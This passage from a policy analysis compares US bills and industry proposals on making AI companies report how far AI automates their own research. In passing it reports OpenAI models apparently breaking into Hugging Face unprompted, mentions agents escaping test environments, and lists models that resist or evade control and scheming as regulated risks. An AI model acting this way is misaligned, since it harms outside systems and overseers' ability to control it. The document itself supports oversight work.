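Whitesides would probably reply that Congress doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and banning AI, a "false choice" he rejected in his office's November announcement of the new AI caucus. This is a fair defence of a limited bill, but not of a voluntary one. Congress could require a handful of companies to report their figures without restricting any models, and then a company like Halden couldn't avoid the questions by refusing to be tested. However, Harrigan has promised no new mandates, so the bill could lose its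 only Republican sponsor if Congress added that requirement.

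## What other laws and proposals would reveal how AI is used to build AI?

No US law requires AI companies to report how much they use AI to build AI, and most of the bills before Congress would not change that. The most informative alternative to H.R. 10180 comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the largest developers to file confidential figures on automated research every quarter. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require a company to tell the Commerce Department within seven days if a model proved able to automate AI research, but two of the bill's words could exclude most real cases. The much broader FRONTIER Act would require companies to report on dangers from the models they use internally, but not on how much research those models do.

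### What companies have to report now

California's SB 53 is the main US law in force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that internal use. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires disclosures specific to AI research automation, according to the IFP plan by Fist and colleagues.

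SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Fist and colleagues point out that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes a little closer to revealing how AI is used to build AI. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. H.R. 10180 would instead let NIST ask which AI helped build the model under test. NIST could ask for a number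 under the bill, whereas the code requires only a description, so a company could presumably satisfy the code with a few general sentences.

In January 2024 the US government privately gathered related information from frontier AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finished the rule.

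Six companies also made voluntary commitments in September, when they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The accord provides for outside audits but doesn't name AI research automation as a risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately given outside evaluators access inside the company. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access can reveal far more than a form, though it lasts only as long as the company allows it.

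### Moran's bill: a report within seven days

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates from June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks. Those developers would then have seven days to report certain events and abilities, most of them familiar dangers such as stolen models, models that resist human control, and help with weapons or cyberattacks.

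The list also includes AI research automation. A developer would have to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI, but only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

The words "when unprompted" are a problem because nearly all AI research by AI starts with a prompt. An engineer tells an agent to find out why a training run keeps failing, or a manager tells a team of agents to make a model better at arithmetic. Read literally, the bill covers neither case. It would apply only if a model started doing AI research without being asked, which is much stranger than what most people are worried about.

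The drafters may have meant a model that needs no step-by-step direction. The Secretary could adopt that interpretation in the guidelines the bill requires, but a company facing a fine could argue for a literal reading. Congress could prevent that argument by replacing "when unprompted" with "with little human direction".

The condition about serious implications should be easier to meet. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law calls recursive self-improvement "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade", so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue, as a company might, that its safeguards are good and that nothing serious follows from automated research.

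Timing is harder because research automation usually grows gradually, whereas a break-in happens on a specific date. Claude's leading role in Anthropic's research grew over several months, so the start of the seven-day period would be hard to identify. A developer would probably file one report when its lawyers decided that the model had met the test. The bill requires supplemental reports when more material information becomes available, so the Commerce Department might get updates. But the department would still learn what a model can do, and not necessarily how much the company uses it.

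Moran's bill handles what happens after a report much better than H.R. 10180 does. If a report shows an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary has 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, including the chair of the House Science Committee. The bill also sets a 30-day deadline, but as worded it seems to apply only to supplemental reports. That would leave an ordinary first report with no deadline, which looks like a drafting mistake.

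A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could inspect its records and issue subpoenas. In return, the bill protects companies that do report:

- Nobody could use a report as evidence in a case against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting rules themselves.
- No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company.
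- The public could not obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Preventing reports from being used against the companies that file them makes sense for incidents, since it makes companies more likely to be frank. It is less clearly right for research automation, where a main purpose of the information is to help the government decide whether it needs new rules. The bill lets officials use a report to respond to or prevent a danger. But if a report showed that a company had stopped supervising its research, a regulator might still have to find the same facts another way.

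The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have been reportable if the Secretary had designated the models involved. The list of reportable incidents includes attempts to get unauthorized access to systems. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to produce, but nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face.

### The FRONTIER Act: reports on internal dangers

Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23 with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee.

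The bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" one, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

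The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement closely follows California's rule. The bill would also cover models that a company never plans to release, which H.R. 10180 does not.

However, the definition of "catastrophic risk" limits what the summaries would reveal, because automating AI research doesn't count by itself. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or similar crime, or a model that evades control.

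Suppose AI agents run 80% of a company's experiments and people look at hardly any of them. If the company thinks its monitoring makes a catastrophe very unlikely, it can write an honest summary without mentioning the 80%. It would have to mention research automation only if it thought the automation made one of the listed disasters more likely.

The bill's rules on incidents are stricter than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, whether or not anyone got hurt. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and companies would disagree about whether it includes an agent briefly getting out of its test environment. Because agents run thousands of tasks a day, counting such cases could mean the department receives five hundred reports a year instead of five.

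Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. These organisations would have access to staff and unredacted records, review internal use as well as public releases, and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. They could reasonably ask how much research goes unsupervised, because it is hard to judge a company's risk controls without knowing that. The bill leaves it to them to decide whether to ask, but this would still be a much better check than H.R. 10180 provides.

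The government could also act on what it learned. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend the use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even within the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the company could challenge it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, compared with $1 million for breaking the reporting rules.

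One part of the bill could make research automation harder to track. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on frontier developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. If California tried to amend SB 53 to require quarterly figures on AI research, companies could argue that federal law prevented it, even though federal law wouldn't itself require those figures.

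#### What the earlier draft had

The FRONTIER Act grew out of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft was closer to H.R. 10180 in one respect, because it listed duties for CAISI's director that included to "monitor and assess overall trends" in AI progress and to compare progress towards "key milestones". The list starts with "shall", so these duties would have been mandatory, unlike the optional assessment in H.R. 10180.

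The draft didn't name AI research automation as one of the milestones, although it would be an obvious choice. It required an annual report to Congress on new model abilities that matter for security, and it authorized $100 million a year for three years. The section on CAISI is not in the FRONTIER Act, but H.R. 9363 has a version with a fifth of the funding.

The draft also protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists reinstatement and double back pay among the remedies for retaliation. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. The omission matters for research automation because employees may be the only people who know that a company's reported figures are misleading. A separate bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would provide this protection if Congress passed it.

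### Compulsory tests and a ban

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would make testing compulsory and create a program for it in the Energy Department within 90 days. The program would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

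Developers would have to provide detailed information on a system's training, design "or other aspects". The text on Congress.wiki prohibits anyone from deploying such a system without complying. The wording seems broad enough for the Energy Department to ask everything that NIST could ask under H.R. 10180. But a company like Halden, the invented developer with a lot to hide, could no longer avoid the questions by declining the test, and would have to answer or keep its model off the market.

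The fine is at least $1 million a day, and the text sets no maximum. A 30-day violation would cost a company at least $30 million, which is the most a single violation of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would cost over the same period. For companies with billions in revenue, the ban on deployment would matter far more than either fine.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, would restrict the development of the most advanced AI instead of just monitoring it. Officials would still need reports, inspections or informants to know whether anyone was breaking the law, because much AI research happens on companies' own computers with models the public never sees. Some of the measures NIST could develop under H.R. 10180 would help enforce a ban, which is one reason people with very different views about slowing AI can support better measurement.

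### Quarterly figures

The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation is the only one here designed to track research automation over time. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report to a federal regulator much as listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, filing every quarter and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

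Each quarterly filing would give the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four broad categories of research. It would also give the share of the AI's output that people had examined.

The plan also deals with the problem of token approval. Companies would have to report on human review against a fixed test, which asks whether people:

- can step in, and do step in, before the AI's work becomes part of other projects;
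- have enough time to assess each piece of work;
- have the information and resources they need to check it;
- keep real control over decisions that the AI makes on its own.

If an engineer approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day without thinking about them, the company could count all 500 as reviewed under H.R. 10180, unless NIST had ruled this out. Under the quarterly plan, the company would find it hard to claim that the engineer had time to assess the changes properly, because there was less than a minute for each.

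The filings would be confidential. The public would get summaries for the category covering safety, testing and oversight, and an annual report combining all the companies' figures. If a filing looked worrying, the regulator could examine the company or send in an accredited private organisation. A company could be penalised for knowingly making a false statement or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That removes one reason a company might understate how automated its research is.

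The hardest part would be deciding what counts as a "material" change. A company clearly should file if the share of its research computing that agents control rises from 20% to 60% in a month, but probably not if it rises only to 24%. The plan leaves the details to the regulator, and settling them can take a long time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies have to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The quarterly filings don't depend on such a definition, so a regulator could start with those.

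In October the group published a more detailed plan for making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta connects the plan to the work of Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which was then shaping the government's relationship with developers. An administration could ask companies for such figures informally before Congress passed a law, but it couldn't impose the penalties.

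### Voluntary publication

IFP wants companies to tell the public, and not only the government. Fist and colleagues list far more than H.R. 10180 mentions:

- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed;
- how often people review or correct the AI's work on each type of task;
- how the number of human researchers is changing as the use of AI grows;
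- how much of a company's progress comes from better methods, more data or more computing;
- what the researchers themselves think is happening.

The comparison of AI-designed and human-designed experiments is especially good because it would give some idea of who came up with the ideas, while most published figures show who did the work. It would also be hard to inflate with trivial tasks, because experiments that use more computing power count for more.

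Publication would let outside researchers check the numbers, compare companies and notice when a definition changed. Under H.R. 10180, a small office with many other duties would have to do this. But IFP would keep these disclosures voluntary, so companies with a lot to hide could publish very little.

IFP also wants CAISI to place its own staff inside frontier companies and to have at least $84 million a year. The placements could matter more than any list of metrics. An official who spends months in a laboratory would hear about things that nobody had thought to put on a form, much as METR's interviews at Anthropic helped it interpret the data. But officials could come to see things the company's way, so CAISI would have to rotate them periodically.

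### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's June blueprint would have developers share with CAISI measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements. The most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release, whereas H.R. 10180 leaves testing voluntary.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release. If it missed the legal deadline for finishing an evaluation, the company could release the model without a penalty. With CAISI's current budget, this could happen quite often, probably with the most complicated models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline, which seems fairer than an automatic release or an indefinite wait.

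The institute's main criticism is that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. CAISI would have to develop the methods with the companies and rely on measurements they supply. The institute argues that whoever defines the benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous. It would consider using government assessors instead of private ones, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

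That criticism is right about recursive self-improvement as a whole. But OpenAI already publishes the success rates of its agents, and Anthropic has estimated how much of its research Claude leads. Congress could require figures like these now and have CAISI work on the harder question of what they imply.

The blueprint's incident-reporting rules applied only to deployed models, so they would have been of little use in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI changed its position after the summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company was developing a framework for monitoring its frontier models and reporting serious misbehaviour, including during internal use. OpenAI also wants companies to notify anyone whose systems their models break into during development. It hopes to start working on common standards with other laboratories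 immediately, and it called on Congress to pass mandatory rules before the end of the session.

According to Lehane, fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening yet, and OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. The company thinks governments should develop common ways to measure progress and agree on when development should slow or stop. H.R. 10180 would help with the measuring but would not address when to slow or stop. Because OpenAI hopes to build automated researchers, outsiders would need some way to tell whether it was keeping its promise to wait until it is safe.

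Anthropic's June proposal was tougher on releases than OpenAI's. The government would test models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and could block or reverse the release of one that failed. Anthropic later circulated a narrower draft bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Either version would give officials a power over releases that H.R. 10180 would not. However, officials wouldn't necessarily learn much from that power about a company that automates its research and keeps its best model for internal use.

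The Center for American Progress would start with a joint select committee of Congress on automated AI research. The committee could hold hearings with senior researchers and, if both chambers gave it subpoena power, demand internal documents. That could produce a lot of information quickly, without waiting for a president to sign a new law. But at the present pace of AI progress, testimony about what AI can do would be out of date within months.

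### Where H.R. 10180 fits

The table compares the proposals with the clearest reporting terms. The "what" column covers only AI research automation and internal use.

| Law or proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10180 | Developers that sign a new testing agreement | How far AI helped build the model, if NIST asks | NIST | During a test before release | None in the bill |
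| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates | A model's ability to speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted" | Commerce Department, then Congress in serious cases | Within 7 days | Up to $2 million a day for failing to report |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks from internal use | Commerce Department | About every 3 months; incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million a day; emergency orders |
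| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Details of training and "other aspects" | Energy Department | Before deployment | No deployment; at least $1 million a day |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in yearly training costs | Share of computing for autonomous research; human review | Federal regulator | Every quarter; material changes within 4 business days | Penalties for false filings or missing records |
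| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers | Measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement | CAISI | Not specified; periodic outside checks | Enforceable, but not specified |
| IFP | Companies that choose to | Detailed figures on use and ability | The public | No schedule | None |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | About every 3 months; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |

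These laws and proposals differ greatly in how soon the government would learn of a change in how AI is used for research. Suppose that in March, Northlake's agents take over most of the research on a model that it plans to release in September. Under the quarterly plan, the regulator would hear within four business days of Northlake noticing the change. Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would hear within a week, but only if "unprompted" covers agents that work from a general instruction. Under the FRONTIER Act or SB 53, the next quarterly summary might or might not mention the change. Under H.R. 10180, NIST would probably hear in August, when it tested the model, if Northlake had signed an agreement and the Director asked about the change.

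H.R. 10180 is the weakest of the federal bills in most respects. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act would both require reporting and impose fines, and the FRONTIER Act would add outside checks and a way to stop a dangerous model. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would require a test.

But H.R. 10180 would specifically cover how much AI a company used to build a model and how much of that work no person reviewed, which those bills don't clearly do. It would also pair this information with a test of the same model's ability to do AI research, so NIST could compare what AI did in building one model with what that model could do in building the next. If the share of unreviewed work was small but the model was an excellent researcher, NIST would have good reason to expect the share to grow.

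The easiest improvement would be to put those questions into the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would already be reporting to the Commerce Department on internal use every three months, and an extra sentence or two could require them to include the share of research that AI did and the share that people reviewed. They would have to answer even if they didn't want NIST to test anything. The Science Committee has a say in both bills, and Obernolte, Whitesides and Harrigan all belong to the new AI caucus, so the people who would need to agree already know each other. The main obstacle would be Harrigan's promise of no new mandates.
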